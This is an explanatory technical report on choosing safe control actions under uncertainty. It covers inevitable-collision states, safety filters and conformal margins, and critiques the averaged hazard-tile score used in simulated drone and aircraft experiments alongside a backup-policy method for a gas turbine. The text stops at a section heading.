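# Choosing safe control actions by scoring predicted trajectories against hazard regions

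## The problem: choosing an action when its outcome cannot be predicted exactly

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a physical system and chooses what the system should do next. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and the program that steers a delivery robot. Many controllers use a model to predict the outcome of each available action, but no model is exact. A drone handles differently with a heavier load, tyres grip less on a wet road, and a pedestrian may or may not step off the kerb. Each action therefore has a range of possible outcomes, some of which may be disastrous.

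Engineers have developed several methods that compare the possible outcomes of an action with a hazard map, which marks regions as deadly, safe or unchecked. One method assigns a number to each kind of region and picks the action whose outcomes score best. Others rule out certain actions or require that an escape route stay open. The methods share a few concepts from control engineering, robotics and statistics.

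### States, actions and predictions

The state of a system is the list of quantities that, together with the action, determine what happens next. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is the distance to the wall and the speed. An action is anything the controller can command at a given moment, such as a braking force. The dynamics are the rule that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A controller can predict further ahead by applying this rule repeatedly. The horizon is how far ahead it predicts, in seconds or in steps.

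Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and brakes as hard as it can. A car that slows at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. With b equal to 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m. Now suppose the controller has only a range for b, from 4 to 6 m/s². The car then needs 100/12 ≈ 8.33 m at best and 100/8 = 12.5 m at worst.

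The interval from 4 to 6 m/s² gives bounds on the car's deceleration without ranking the values between them. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, used bounds of this kind for a simulated drone and a simulated aircraft. They replaced the exact dynamics with what they call a bounding law, which returns a set of states that always contains the true next state. This works only if the interval is wide enough to include the true value. If the car's true deceleration were 3.5 m/s², it would need 14.3 m to stop, and a controller relying on the 12.5 m figure would underestimate the distance without detecting the error.

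The other way to describe uncertainty is with probabilities. If every value of b between 4 and 6 were equally likely, the car would have an even chance of stopping within 10 m, since that takes a b of at least 5. The bounds alone do not determine this probability, so a controller that has only bounds must prepare for the worst value in the interval. This can make it too cautious. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* points out that a robot among many people would have to stop and wait far too often if it avoided every state from which a collision might be unavoidable. Its method instead estimates the probability of a collision and lets the robot move when that probability is acceptable. Someone must then justify the probabilities and decide how much risk is acceptable.

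Probabilities can also represent two kinds of uncertainty. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates randomness in the environment from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the model. A gust of wind is environmental randomness, while the uncertainty about the car's b is mostly epistemic, because a single test stop on the same road would reveal a good deal about it.

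The predicted set is the set of all states the system might be in after an action, given what is unknown about its dynamics. It usually grows as the prediction reaches further ahead. After t seconds of braking, the car has covered 10t − bt²/2 metres, so the gap between its positions under the strongest and weakest brakes is t² metres. The gap is 25 cm after 0.5 seconds, 1 m after 1 second and 2.25 m after 1.5 seconds, and it reaches 4.17 m once the car has stopped in both cases.

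Uncertainty tends to grow with each step of a prediction. The first step turns one known state into a set of states. The second starts from every state in that set and again applies every possible value of the unknowns, which adds more uncertainty. In the car's case, one second of braking leaves its speed anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s. That difference would spread the possible positions further apart during the next second even if the car slowed at the same rate in every case from then on. Uncertainty can also shrink, since the car's speed is certain again once it stops. But Mannucci and colleagues found that their predictions "tend to bloat", so they kept the horizon down to a few steps. Learned models have a similar weakness because, as Wang and colleagues note, their errors can accumulate over a predicted trajectory. A long horizon may therefore produce a predicted set too large to be useful,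 while a short one can miss a danger just beyond it.

### Fatal states and the states that lead to them

A fatal state is one that counts as failure whatever else the system achieves. Mannucci and colleagues define it broadly, including crashes, an empty battery that ends the task, and injury to a bystander. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and they stipulate that no amount of future reward can make up for a fatal state. For the car, the fatal states are those in which it touches the wall while still moving.

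Just before a crash, a car has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid doing so. In *Inevitable collision states. A step towards safer robots?*, Fraichard and Asama (2003) introduced the name "inevitable collision state" in robotics for a state from which the system eventually hits an obstacle no matter what trajectory it follows. Mannucci and colleagues extended the idea to all kinds of failure and use the term "lead-to-fatal states". Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, call them "irrecoverable".

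Such a state can be seconds or minutes away from the failure. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives an obvious example, a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall, and a less obvious one, a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. The aeroplane may fly for some time without touching anything, but if no sequence of actions can avoid an eventual collision, every state inside the cave is in the region of inevitable collision. So is every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid entering the cave.

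A controller therefore cannot keep a system safe merely by checking that nothing has gone wrong so far. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that appears to violate no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. A state is safe in the weak sense if it is not fatal now, and in the strong sense if failure can be avoided for ever. Sue and colleagues define the strong sense exactly: from every state in the safe set, some action leads to another state in the set, so the controller always has an acceptable action. They contrast a car a kilometre from the kerb with one a metre from it at 80 km/h. In practice, the strong sense is hard to establish, particularly when obstacles move, and *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* acknowledges that ensuring safety for ever is not possible in general.

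A sensor can detect a fatal state, because that depends only on the present situation, such as whether there is a wall at the car's position. Whether a state is lead-to-fatal depends on everything that could happen next. Suppose a radar measures 10 m to the wall. At 1 m/s the car can stop within 13 cm even on its weakest brakes, but at 20 m/s it needs at least 33 m and will crash. The radar reading is the same in both cases. A speedometer would help only if the controller also used a model of the brakes to calculate the stopping distance. Mannucci and colleagues gave their controller a warning signal that switches on when danger lies within a known range, and they stress that it reveals fatal states but not lead-to-fatal ones. Calculating whether a state is lead-to-fatal is easy for a car on a straight line, but LaValle writes that for more complicated systems there is no practical way to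 determine accurately whether a state belongs to the region of inevitable collision.

The remaining states make up the uncertain region. The controller does not know whether they are fatal, often because nobody has looked there. Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018), in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, studied robots that discover obstacles only as they move. They describe a robot whose stopping distance at top speed is longer than the range of its sensor. If it reaches top speed before an obstacle in its path comes into view, it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes immediately. To guarantee that it won't collide with anything, the robot must therefore stay out of inevitable collision states, treating all unobserved space as solid.

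Uncertainty about the dynamics has a similar effect, even when the controller has a perfect map. In the braking example, the wall's position is known and only b is unknown. At 10 m/s, the uncertainty in b divides the possible distances into three zones.

| Distance to the wall | Result of full braking from now on | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12.5 m | The car stops in time for every b between 4 and 6 m/s² | Safe |
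| Between 8.33 and 12.5 m | The car stops in time for some values of b and hits the wall for others | Uncertain |
| Less than 8.33 m | The car hits the wall for every b between 4 and 6 m/s² | Lead-to-fatal |

"Safe" has its strong sense here, because a car that has stopped short of the wall can stay there. The example assumes that the car cannot steer, that its brakes act at once and that the wall does not move. The middle zone exists only because b is not known exactly. A real car has one value of b, and so one minimum distance from which it can stop in time. From 10 m, for instance, it stops if b is at least 5. Measuring b would narrow the zone. Higher speed widens it, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 20 m/s the borders move out to 33.3 and 50 m, and the zone is four times as wide.

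### Reachable sets, safety filters and shields

The forward reachable set contains every state a system can reach from its current state. The predicted set is the part of that set the system can reach when the controller's action is fixed and only the unknowns vary.

The backward reachable set of a region contains the states from which the system can be driven, or can be forced, into that region. When the region is a hazard and the controller is doing its best to stay out, these are the lead-to-fatal states. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, describe this as growing the obstacles in the state space. For example, a collision with a wall becomes unavoidable at a greater distance for a fast car than for a slow one. The safety value function refines this idea by assigning each state the smallest future distance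 to failure under the best control and the worst disturbance.

A safety filter checks each proposed action while the system runs and changes any that it classifies as unsafe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor, which evaluates each action, and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. For the replacement, many filters have a backup manoeuvre or controller that can return the system to a safe region.

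A shield is a safety filter that uses a model to identify unsafe actions and removes them from the list of available actions. The controller then chooses among the rest.

### Margins from past errors

Bounds need somebody to vouch for the interval, and probabilities need somebody to vouch for the distribution. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes do with a record of past errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the recipe. Take any predictor, good or bad, and run it on n cases that played no part in building it. Note the size of the error each time and sort the errors from smallest to largest. Then choose a failure rate α. The margin is the

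⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 past errors and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90. The 90th smallest error is the margin, and the next error will stay within it with a probability of 90%.

To prove this, we rank the new error together with the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If nothing sets the new case apart from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (leaving ties aside). It stays within the margin exactly when it takes one of the first 90. The proof assumes nothing about the predictor or the shape of the distribution.

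For the car, a crude predictor might use b = 5 and always forecast a stop in 10 m. If engineers have recorded 99 full stops from 10 m/s and the 90th smallest error was 1.8 m, the next stop will take between 8.2 and 11.8 m with a probability of 90%. A worse predictor would have a wider margin, but the margin would still be valid.

High confidence requires a lot of data. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum as (1 − α)/α past errors, where α is the allowed probability of failure. With fewer, the rank in the formula exceeds the number of errors in the list, and the margin becomes infinite. Confidence of 90% requires 9 errors, 99.9% requires 999, and a failure rate of one in a million requires 999,999.

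As Lindemann and colleagues explain, the guarantee is also an average over many runs, each with fresh calibration data, and does not settle what will happen in one run. They tested this on a simulated robot with noisy sensors, repeating the procedure 500 times with a target of 95%. The margin held in 96.3% of the repetitions with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. If an engineer calibrates once and keeps the margin, its true coverage depends on that one sample. By the formula they quote for how coverage varies between calibration samples, the true coverage of a margin from 99 errors with a 90% target typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, compared with about one point for 999 errors.

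All of this assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would leave their joint probability unchanged. Repeated stops on the same dry road plausibly meet this condition, but dry stops followed by a stop on ice do not. Successive moments of a single drive are also a problem because each depends on the one before. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) warns that predictions for moving systems can easily violate the assumption. One remedy, used in *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), is to count each complete run as a single case. The errors within a run may then depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs themselves are exchangeable.

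Prediction is harder when the controller's own choices change what it is trying to predict. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) gives the example of pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car. If the car accelerates, they may decide differently, and earlier records of their behavior would no longer apply. The car's plan depends on the safety margin, which depends on what pedestrians do, which in turn depends on the plan.

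A planner that compares hundreds of candidate actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome will tend to pick one that the model has predicted too favourably. An error margin that is wide enough for 90% of predicted trajectories may therefore be wide enough less often for the trajectory the planner selects. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which puts a conformal margin around trajectories predicted by a learned model, cautions that its guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all the candidates a planner examines.

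## Weighted scoring on a map of tiles: a simulated quadrotor and aircraft

A controller that assigns a number to each kind of region can score an action with many possible outcomes by averaging their numbers. Mannucci and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built such a controller for programs that learn to fly by trial and error. These programs must try actions to learn about them, but a drone that tries actions at random soon hits a wall. The group's earlier algorithm, SHERPA, searched at every step for a manoeuvre that would take the vehicle back near a state it had already visited. The 2016 method replaces that search with a score and a table of possible transitions computed before the flight.

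### Turning the state space into a graph

Mannucci and colleagues first divided the state space into tiles. Their simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flies in a square room 10 m wide. Its state consists of two position coordinates, speed, heading and pitch. Pitch takes only three values (tilted forwards, level or tilted backwards), and they divided each of the other four quantities into 20 equal intervals, which gives 20⁴ × 3 = 480,000 tiles. Each tile covers half a metre in both directions of the room, 0.12 m/s of speed and 18° of heading.

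The list of actions also has to be short. The drone has five: tilt forwards, tilt backwards, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise or do nothing.

Next, the program connects the tiles. The drone's acceleration and turning rate are not known exactly, but the acceleration lies between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s² and the turning rate between 45° and 60° per second. For each tile and each action, the program computes every state the drone could reach half a second later, from any starting point in the tile and with any values in those ranges. It then draws an arrow to each tile that contains any of these states. If any of the states lies outside the state space, for example beyond a wall, the program draws no arrows for that action, so the controller cannot choose it from that tile.

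The finished graph makes prediction quick, because the controller only has to follow arrows, but it rounds every prediction outwards to whole tiles. In each half-second step, the drone turns by between 22.5° and 30°, or 1.25 to 1.67 tiles, so the arrows lead to tiles one or two places further round. After five steps, the true turn is between 112.5° and 150°, a spread of 37.5°, while the graph's range is five to ten tiles, or 90° to 180°, a spread of 90°.

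Tiles that are too large for the time step cause a related error. A drone moving at 0.1 m/s takes five seconds to cross a half-metre tile, but if it starts near the edge, it can enter the next tile within one half-second step. Because all the states in a tile share the same arrows, the graph includes paths in which the drone crosses a whole tile at every step, as if it were flying at 1 m/s. Mannucci and colleagues recommend balancing tile size against the time step. Finer tiles would help, but halving all four intervals would multiply the number of tiles by 16.

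### Labelling tiles from a warning signal

The controller starts without a hazard map and builds one from a warning signal. For the drone, this signal is on whenever a wall is less than 2.5 m away. Such a signal could come from a distance sensor, an existing alarm or a human expert.

Every tile starts as uncertain. While the signal is off, the controller labels every tile entirely within range as safe, and the one the drone is in as explored. When the signal comes on, at least one tile in range must contain a fatal state, but the signal does not indicate which. The controller therefore labels every still-uncertain tile that is at least partly within range as possibly fatal.

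This marks many harmless tiles as dangerous. In the original description, a later all-clear near such a tile marks it safe again. Nunes (2019) re-ran both of the group's experiments in a Delft master's thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but made the danger label permanent and accepted the extra caution.

"Safe" has only its weak sense here, because the signal does not reveal lead-to-fatal states. In one tile, for example, the drone is half a metre from a wall and flying straight at it at 1.2 m/s. It needs 1.2 m to stop even with the strongest acceleration in the range, and it cannot turn away in time, yet the controller can label the tile safe from a distance. The controller can detect this kind of danger only if its predictions reach the wall.

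### Scoring a command

Each label has a value, and the gaps between the values are very uneven: 1 for an explored tile, 0 for a safe one, −100 for an uncertain one and −10⁶ (minus one million) for one that may be fatal. Mannucci and colleagues call the resulting score the operative metric. If C is a predicted set of |C| tiles and q(v) is the value of tile v, the score is the plain average:

score(C) = (1/|C|) × Σ q(v), summed over all tiles v in C.

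The controller scores commands, each of which repeats one action for three, four or five steps. A shorter command might end before slowly changing quantities have responded, and a longer one would let the predicted set grow too large. Mannucci and colleagues used only one action per command because the effects of different actions might conflict over such short periods. With five actions and three lengths, the drone has 15 commands to compare.

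For each command, the controller starts at the drone's current tile and follows the arrows for the chosen action. It repeats this from every tile it reaches, using the same action, until the command ends. The final tiles form the predicted set, and the controller averages their values. It carries out only the first action of the best command, observes the new state, updates the labels and begins again. Control engineers call this method "model predictive control".

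### What averaging does to a hazard

The scores of a few predicted sets show how the weights work together.

| Predicted set | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 tiles, all safe | 0 |
| 99 explored tiles and 1 uncertain | −0.01 |
| Any number of tiles, all uncertain | −100 |
| 9,999 safe tiles and 1 possibly fatal | −100 |
| 99 safe tiles and 1 possibly fatal | −10,000 |
| 95 safe tiles and 5 possibly fatal | −50,000 |
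| 9 safe tiles and 1 possibly fatal | −100,000 |

For most purposes, the weights act as an order of priority. As long as predicted sets have fewer than about 9,900 tiles, any set that contains a possibly fatal tile scores worse than any set without one. At 10,000 tiles, a set with one possibly fatal tile and the rest safe scores no worse than a set in which every tile is uncertain, and above 10,000 tiles it scores better.

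The averaging does more harm when every available command touches the danger zone, which is when a good choice matters most. Suppose one command leads to 10 possible tiles and another to 100, and each set includes one possibly fatal tile. The second command scores ten times better, although it differs only in being harder to predict. It would still score better if its set contained five possibly fatal tiles. A controller that uses this score can therefore choose a command because its outcome is more uncertain.

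Dividing by the number of tiles is a mistake because it treats every tile in the predicted set as equally likely, whereas interval dynamics give only the limits of what can happen. The drone has one true acceleration and one true turning rate, and if these carry it into the fatal tile, it doesn't help that the other 99 tiles were safe.

However, averaging has an advantage over scoring each command by its worst tile. The controller labels so many tiles as possibly fatal that, when the drone is close to a wall, every command may touch at least one of them. A worst-tile rule would then give every command −10⁶ and would not distinguish between them, while the average would still favour the command with the smallest share of marked tiles. This report later compares other rules for combining outcomes on a single braking problem.

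Many learning methods try to make a program safe by giving it a large negative reward for entering a dangerous state. Nunes argues that averaging can hide even a severe penalty if the dangerous event is rare, and he prefers methods that keep the system out of such states altogether. He counts the tile method among these, but his formula for the score divides by the number of tiles, so the same objection applies to it.

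Satellite operators call this problem dilution. Before two objects in orbit pass close to each other, analysts estimate how far apart they will be and how large the error in that estimate might be, then use both to calculate a probability of collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that as the tracking data get worse, this probability first rises and then falls.

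Suppose an analyst expects two satellites with a combined radius of 10 m to miss each other by 50 m. If the standard deviation of the error is 20 m in each direction, the standard calculation gives a collision probability of about 0.6%. The probability peaks at about 1.5% when the standard deviation is 35 m, then falls to 0.44% at 100 m and 0.02% at 500 m. A NASA group that Balch and colleagues cite treats a probability above 0.044% as high risk, so the encounter would count as high risk with fairly good data but not with very poor data.

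With an error of 500 m, the calculated probability of a collision cannot exceed 0.02%, even if the analyst's best estimate is a direct hit. The method would therefore give at least 99.98% confidence in a safe pass every time, including when the satellites are about to collide. Balch and colleagues call this "false confidence". One could defend the low probability, since a collision is unlikely if the satellites might be anywhere within a kilometre of each other, and this way of calculating it is natural in Bayesian statistics. Balch and colleagues answer that only the measurements are random, not the orbits. They recommend that operators move a satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap. Under that rule, worse data do not hide a danger, but they lead to more manoeuvres, which use fuel.

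Space agencies still use the probability. Hejduk, Snow and Newman describe it in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* as the principal and widely accepted measure of collision likelihood, but acknowledge that it can give a false sense of safety. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) gives the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example of dilution. The tile score is cruder, since it counts tiles instead of using a measured distribution of errors, but in both cases a hazard of fixed size carries less weight as the region of possible outcomes grows.

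The score can also miss a collision because it uses only the tiles at the end of a command. Suppose the drone is flying at 1.2 m/s towards a pillar that fills the second tile ahead, and all other tiles are safe. The drone moves forward one or two tiles in each step, so it is three to six tiles ahead of its starting point after three steps, four to eight after four, and five to ten after five. None of these ranges includes the pillar, so flying straight scores 0, even though the drone may be inside the pillar after one or two steps. Scoring the tiles at every step would reveal this collision.

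This gap mattered less than it might have in the two experiments. The walls of the room and the limits on the aircraft's altitude and angle of attack were also edges of the state space. The graph has no arrows for an action that might leave the state space, so the controller discarded any command that risked crossing one of these edges at any step. The experiments therefore tested the score together with this hard rule.

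### A rival score based on familiarity

Mannucci and colleagues also tried a score that ignores the labels and asks how close a command keeps the system to places it has already been. They call it the proximity metric. Each tile has an index τ, a list of numbers that gives its position in the grid. The distance between two tiles is

dist(v, v′) = ‖ρ ∗ (τ − τ′)‖,

where ρ is a list of positive weights, one for each quantity in the state, and ∗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The double bars stand for ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The proximity of a tile is minus its distance to the nearest tile the system has visited, so higher is better and 0 is the maximum.

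The weights can change which visited tile counts as nearest. Suppose two quantities have weights 2 and 1. A visited tile two places away in the first quantity and four in the second is at a weighted distance of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7. A second visited tile, four places away in the first quantity only, is at a weighted distance of 8. Without the weights, the second tile would be nearer, at a distance of 4 compared with about 4.5 for the first.

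For a predicted set C with centre c, the score is

proximity(C) = proximity(c) − η × (distance from c to the furthest tile in C),

with η = 0.3 in the drone task. For a given centre, a more spread-out set always scores lower, so this score penalises unpredictability where the average can reward it. On the other hand, it contains no information about hazards. A command that ends in a fatal tile close to a familiar one could score well, so Mannucci and colleagues require a separate check that discards unsafe commands or penalises them heavily.

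The largest weights go to the quantities that are hardest to control. For the drone, the weights are 5 for each coordinate, 2 for speed and 1 each for heading and pitch, which the actions change directly. For the aircraft, they are 6 for altitude, 4 for pitch angle, 2 for angle of attack and 1 for pitch rate.

### The quadrotor: enough time to turn away

Each run began with the drone in the middle of the room, flying in a random direction at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s. The simulation drew the drone's true acceleration and turning rate at random from their intervals. A run counted as a success if the drone lasted 300 steps (150 seconds) without touching a wall or exceeding 1.2 m/s.

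With random actions, the drone flew for an average of 19.3 steps, a little under ten seconds. With the weighted score, it completed every run. At first it flew at a constant speed and changed only its heading. After exploring the middle of the room, it also began to tilt forwards and backwards. It usually avoided walls by turning, but when it was heading into a corner and turning was unreliable, it tilted back and reversed.

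With the proximity score, the drone completed 44% of its runs. The mean duration was 161 steps, and the shortest run ended after 34. The outcome depended largely on what the drone did in the first few moments. If it happened to begin with a steady turn, turning became familiar, so it kept circling, which was safe but explored almost nothing. Otherwise it slowed down and drifted towards a wall before tilting back. If it was slow enough by then, it reversed and settled into flying back and forth, and if not, it crashed.

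The hard rule against leaving the room cannot alone explain the weighted score's success, since the controller with the proximity score used the same graph and still failed in more than half of its runs. The weighted score succeeded largely because the task suits a short horizon. Even at the slowest turning rate, the drone needs only two seconds to turn through 90°, and at 0.5 m/s it moves about 64 cm closer to the wall during the turn. The controller predicts up to 2.5 seconds ahead, so its predictions can cover the whole turn. Braking from the top speed would be harder, because with the weakest acceleration the drone would need five seconds and 3 m to stop, which is longer than the horizon and farther than the range of the warning signal.

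### The aircraft: a horizon that was too short

In the other task, an aircraft flying at a constant 300 ft/s (91 m/s) had to stay within 80 ft (24 m) of its starting altitude for one minute, simulated in 600 steps of a tenth of a second. It also had to keep its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, between −15° and 12° to avoid a stall. The controller could move only the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, and could set it to −4°, −2°, 2° or 4°. The elevator's effectiveness was known to within 5%. The warning signal came on within 30 ft of an altitude limit or 6° of a limit on the angle of attack. The grid divided each of four quantities into 25 intervals, which made 390,625 tiles.

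This time, the controller failed in most runs with either score. Random actions kept the aircraft within its limits for 60 steps on average. With the weighted score, the controller completed 15.7% of its runs and lasted 154 steps on average, but its shortest run was 58 steps, less than the random average. With the proximity score, it completed 22% of its runs and lasted 350 steps on average, and its shortest run was 129 steps.

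The uncertainty in the elevator was small, so it can hardly be the main cause. The trouble is that the elevator affects altitude only indirectly. Moving it changes the pitch rate, which gradually changes the angle of attack. This bends the flight path up or down, which then changes the altitude. The longest command lasted five steps, or half a second. According to the equations of motion that Mannucci and colleagues give, holding the elevator fully up rather than fully down for that long changes the final altitude by less than half a foot, while a tile is 6.4 ft high. The choice of command therefore makes almost no visible difference to altitude within the horizon.

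Mannucci and colleagues describe a typical failure with the weighted score. The aircraft starts level and begins a gentle descent. At a slope of 2°, it loses about 10 ft per second, or 5 ft within the horizon. In the middle of an altitude band 160 ft deep, every tile it might reach in that time is safe. A command that levels the aircraft therefore scores no better than one that lets it sink, so the controller does not correct the descent.

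As the aircraft nears the lower limit, commands start to become unavailable. Even when the aircraft sinks by only a foot in a step, the graph allows for a drop of a whole tile. A five-step command may therefore reach five tiles (32 ft) down and a three-step command three tiles (19 ft), so the longest commands should become unavailable about 32 ft above the limit and the shortest about 19 ft above it. In the recorded run, the five-step commands did become unavailable first and the three-step commands last.

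After about 13.5 seconds, the controller had discarded every command, so it chose one at random, and the aircraft soon left its altitude band. The controller discarded any command that might take the aircraft past the limit, even if it wasn't certain to, so one of the discarded commands may still have been safe. An aircraft 19 ft above the limit and descending at 2° takes nearly two seconds to reach it. But the controller had not ranked the discarded commands, so it was as likely to push the nose down as to pull it up.

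Changing the four weights would not have solved this. In the middle of the band, the commands all led to nearly the same altitudes, and once the aircraft was close to the limit, there were no commands left to score. A longer horizon would make the elevator's effects visible, but it would also enlarge the predicted sets and so increase the dilution. An alternative is to analyse the whole graph in advance as a game against the unknowns, as some shields do to find lead-to-fatal tiles at any distance from the failure.

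The proximity score lasted longer because it gives altitude the largest weight, so it favours commands that keep the aircraft near heights it has already visited. In one successful run, the aircraft stayed within 1° of level flight for the full minute. But this score does not return a descending aircraft to its starting altitude. Each new height counts as visited, so the nearest visited tile is always just behind the aircraft. Mannucci and colleagues call this a trailing effect. In the failure they describe, the aircraft settled into a steady, shallow descent, ran out of safe commands after about 27 seconds and switched to random actions as well.

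### Running the experiments again

Nunes repeated both experiments three years later, with 100 runs for each score. He used the same intervals, weights and command lengths, and also tried a combination that uses the proximity score while the warning signal is off and the weighted score while it is on.

| Score | Drone, 2016 | Drone, 2019 | Aircraft, 2016 | Aircraft, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of labels | 100% | 99% | 15.7% | 54% |
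| Proximity | 44% | 7% | 22% | 90% |
| Combination | not tested | 28% | not tested | 88% |

In both studies, the weighted score is the better of the two original scores for the drone, and the proximity score is better for the aircraft. The completion rates differ widely between the studies, however, rising from 15.7% to 54% in one case and from 22% to 90% in another. Chance is a poor explanation for these rises, because a rate near 50% from 100 runs has a standard error of about five percentage points. One known difference between the two versions is the permanent label for possibly fatal tiles, but Nunes does not identify a cause for the gap. The percentages therefore depend heavily on details of the program, so only the ranking deserves much trust.

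In each task, the combination performed better than one score and worse than the other. Nunes recommends it for systems where nobody knows in advance which score will work. He also tried the opposite arrangement, using the proximity score when the warning was on, and found it performed worse.

In a further test on the aircraft, Nunes changed only how the controller predicts. He replaced intervals with ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres in the state space, and estimated the model's error from 50 random trial actions at the start. The proximity score's completion rate fell from 90% to 85%, while the weighted score's fell from 54% to 11%. The weighted score averages over all the tiles in a predicted set, so it is sensitive to the set's size and shape, whereas the proximity score uses only the set's centre and furthest tile.

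The weighted score was also too slow. In the aircraft task, the controller had to make a decision every 0.1 seconds, but each one took 0.33 seconds on a laptop processor. The proximity score took less than a thousandth of a second. Most of the difference came from updating the labels of all the tiles within range of the warning signal after every step. Nunes suggests predicting further ahead to make the controller safer, but notes that each additional step would require more computation. The Delft group approached the aircraft problem differently. In *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) built safety metrics into OptiSHERPA, a successor to SHERPA, and tested it on an altitude task.

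## Requiring a way back: backup manoeuvres during learning

In the altitude task, the tile score let the aircraft sink until no commands were left, without any check that it could still recover. Other methods reject even a promising action unless the controller already has a backup manoeuvre that will still work after the action is taken.

### Four classes of danger in a gas turbine

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues proposed a way for learning programs to experiment on industrial plant without damaging it. They call a transition from one state to the next fatal if its reward falls below a fixed threshold, and derive all their other classes from this one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

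| Class | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | (applies only to transitions and actions) | May cause a fatal transition |
| Supercritical | No policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur | May lead to a supercritical state |
| Critical | Not supercritical, but at least one action is fatal or supercritical | May lead to a critical state, but not to anything worse |
| Safe | Neither critical nor supercritical | None of the above |

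"Supercritical" is slightly broader than "lead-to-fatal". When outcomes are random, a state is supercritical if no policy can rule out failure, even when failure is unlikely. If the braking car's deceleration varied at random between 4 and 6 m/s², its whole uncertain zone would be supercritical.

Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simulated gas turbine. Burning more fuel produces more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the controller raises f by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. The new humming is the larger of 2fh and f/5, where f is the new fuel level, and the reward is

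4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)².

A transition is fatal if the reward is below −1.

Humming can therefore grow whenever the fuel level is above 0.5, and it keeps growing while the controller brings the fuel back down in steps of 0.05. Suppose the turbine starts at f = 0.5 and h = 0.1, and the controller raises the fuel at every step. The equations give these values for steps six, seven and eight.

| Fuel | Humming | Reward | Humming by the time steady cuts bring fuel back to 0.5 | Class of state |
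|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 2.1 | Safe |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | 5.7 | Critical |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | 17.3 | Supercritical |

With fuel at 0.5, the limit on humming is about 7.2. At 0.85, the controller can still return to safety, but only if it cuts fuel immediately, without holding it steady for even one step. At 0.90, the reward is the highest so far, but every sequence of actions leads to a fatal transition. Even if the controller cuts fuel at every step from there, the reward drops below −1 on the fourth step.

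### A learned safety function and a fixed backup

To recognise such states in advance, the program needs what Hans and colleagues call a safety function. This function estimates the smallest reward the system would receive if it took a given action in a given state and then followed a fixed backup policy. The program tries an action only if this estimate is above the threshold. Because the function takes a minimum over the whole trajectory, a failure halfway through counts as much as one at the end, unlike in the tile score.

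The program learns the safety function as it explores, by fitting a quadratic formula to the minimum rewards it has recorded in similar situations. It explores in levels, first trying every apparently safe action in the starting state, then doing the same in the states it has just discovered, so the explored area expands gradually.

The backup policy can be an existing controller, which many industrial plants already have. For the turbine, Hans and colleagues wrote a simple one that raises fuel when f is at most 0.4 and cuts it otherwise. Where no such controller exists, the program has to learn one. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable for this because it maximises a sum of rewards, in which many good steps can outweigh a disastrous one. They replaced the sum with a minimum:

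Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

Here R is the immediate reward and s′ is a possible next state. For each s′, the formula takes the smaller of the immediate reward and the highest minimum reward the controller can guarantee from s′ onward. It then takes the lowest of these values over all s′. The safety value function has the same structure, with distance to failure in place of reward.

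Hans and colleagues ran one experiment with the hand-written backup and another with a backup learned from 324 transitions recorded from a teacher. Neither experiment had a fatal transition, and both explored a large part of the state space. The learned backup was worse at recovering, so the program judged actions unsafe earlier than necessary and explored a smaller area. Still, training a neural network on the transitions recorded in either experiment produced a policy with an average reward of 1.166, the same as the best possible policy.

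This was a simulation with two state variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues require that a safe policy exists and that exploration begins in a safe state, but those conditions do not guarantee safety, because the estimated safety function may be wrong about an action the program has never tried. They list estimating the function's error among the open questions.

### SHERPA: searching for a new backup at every step

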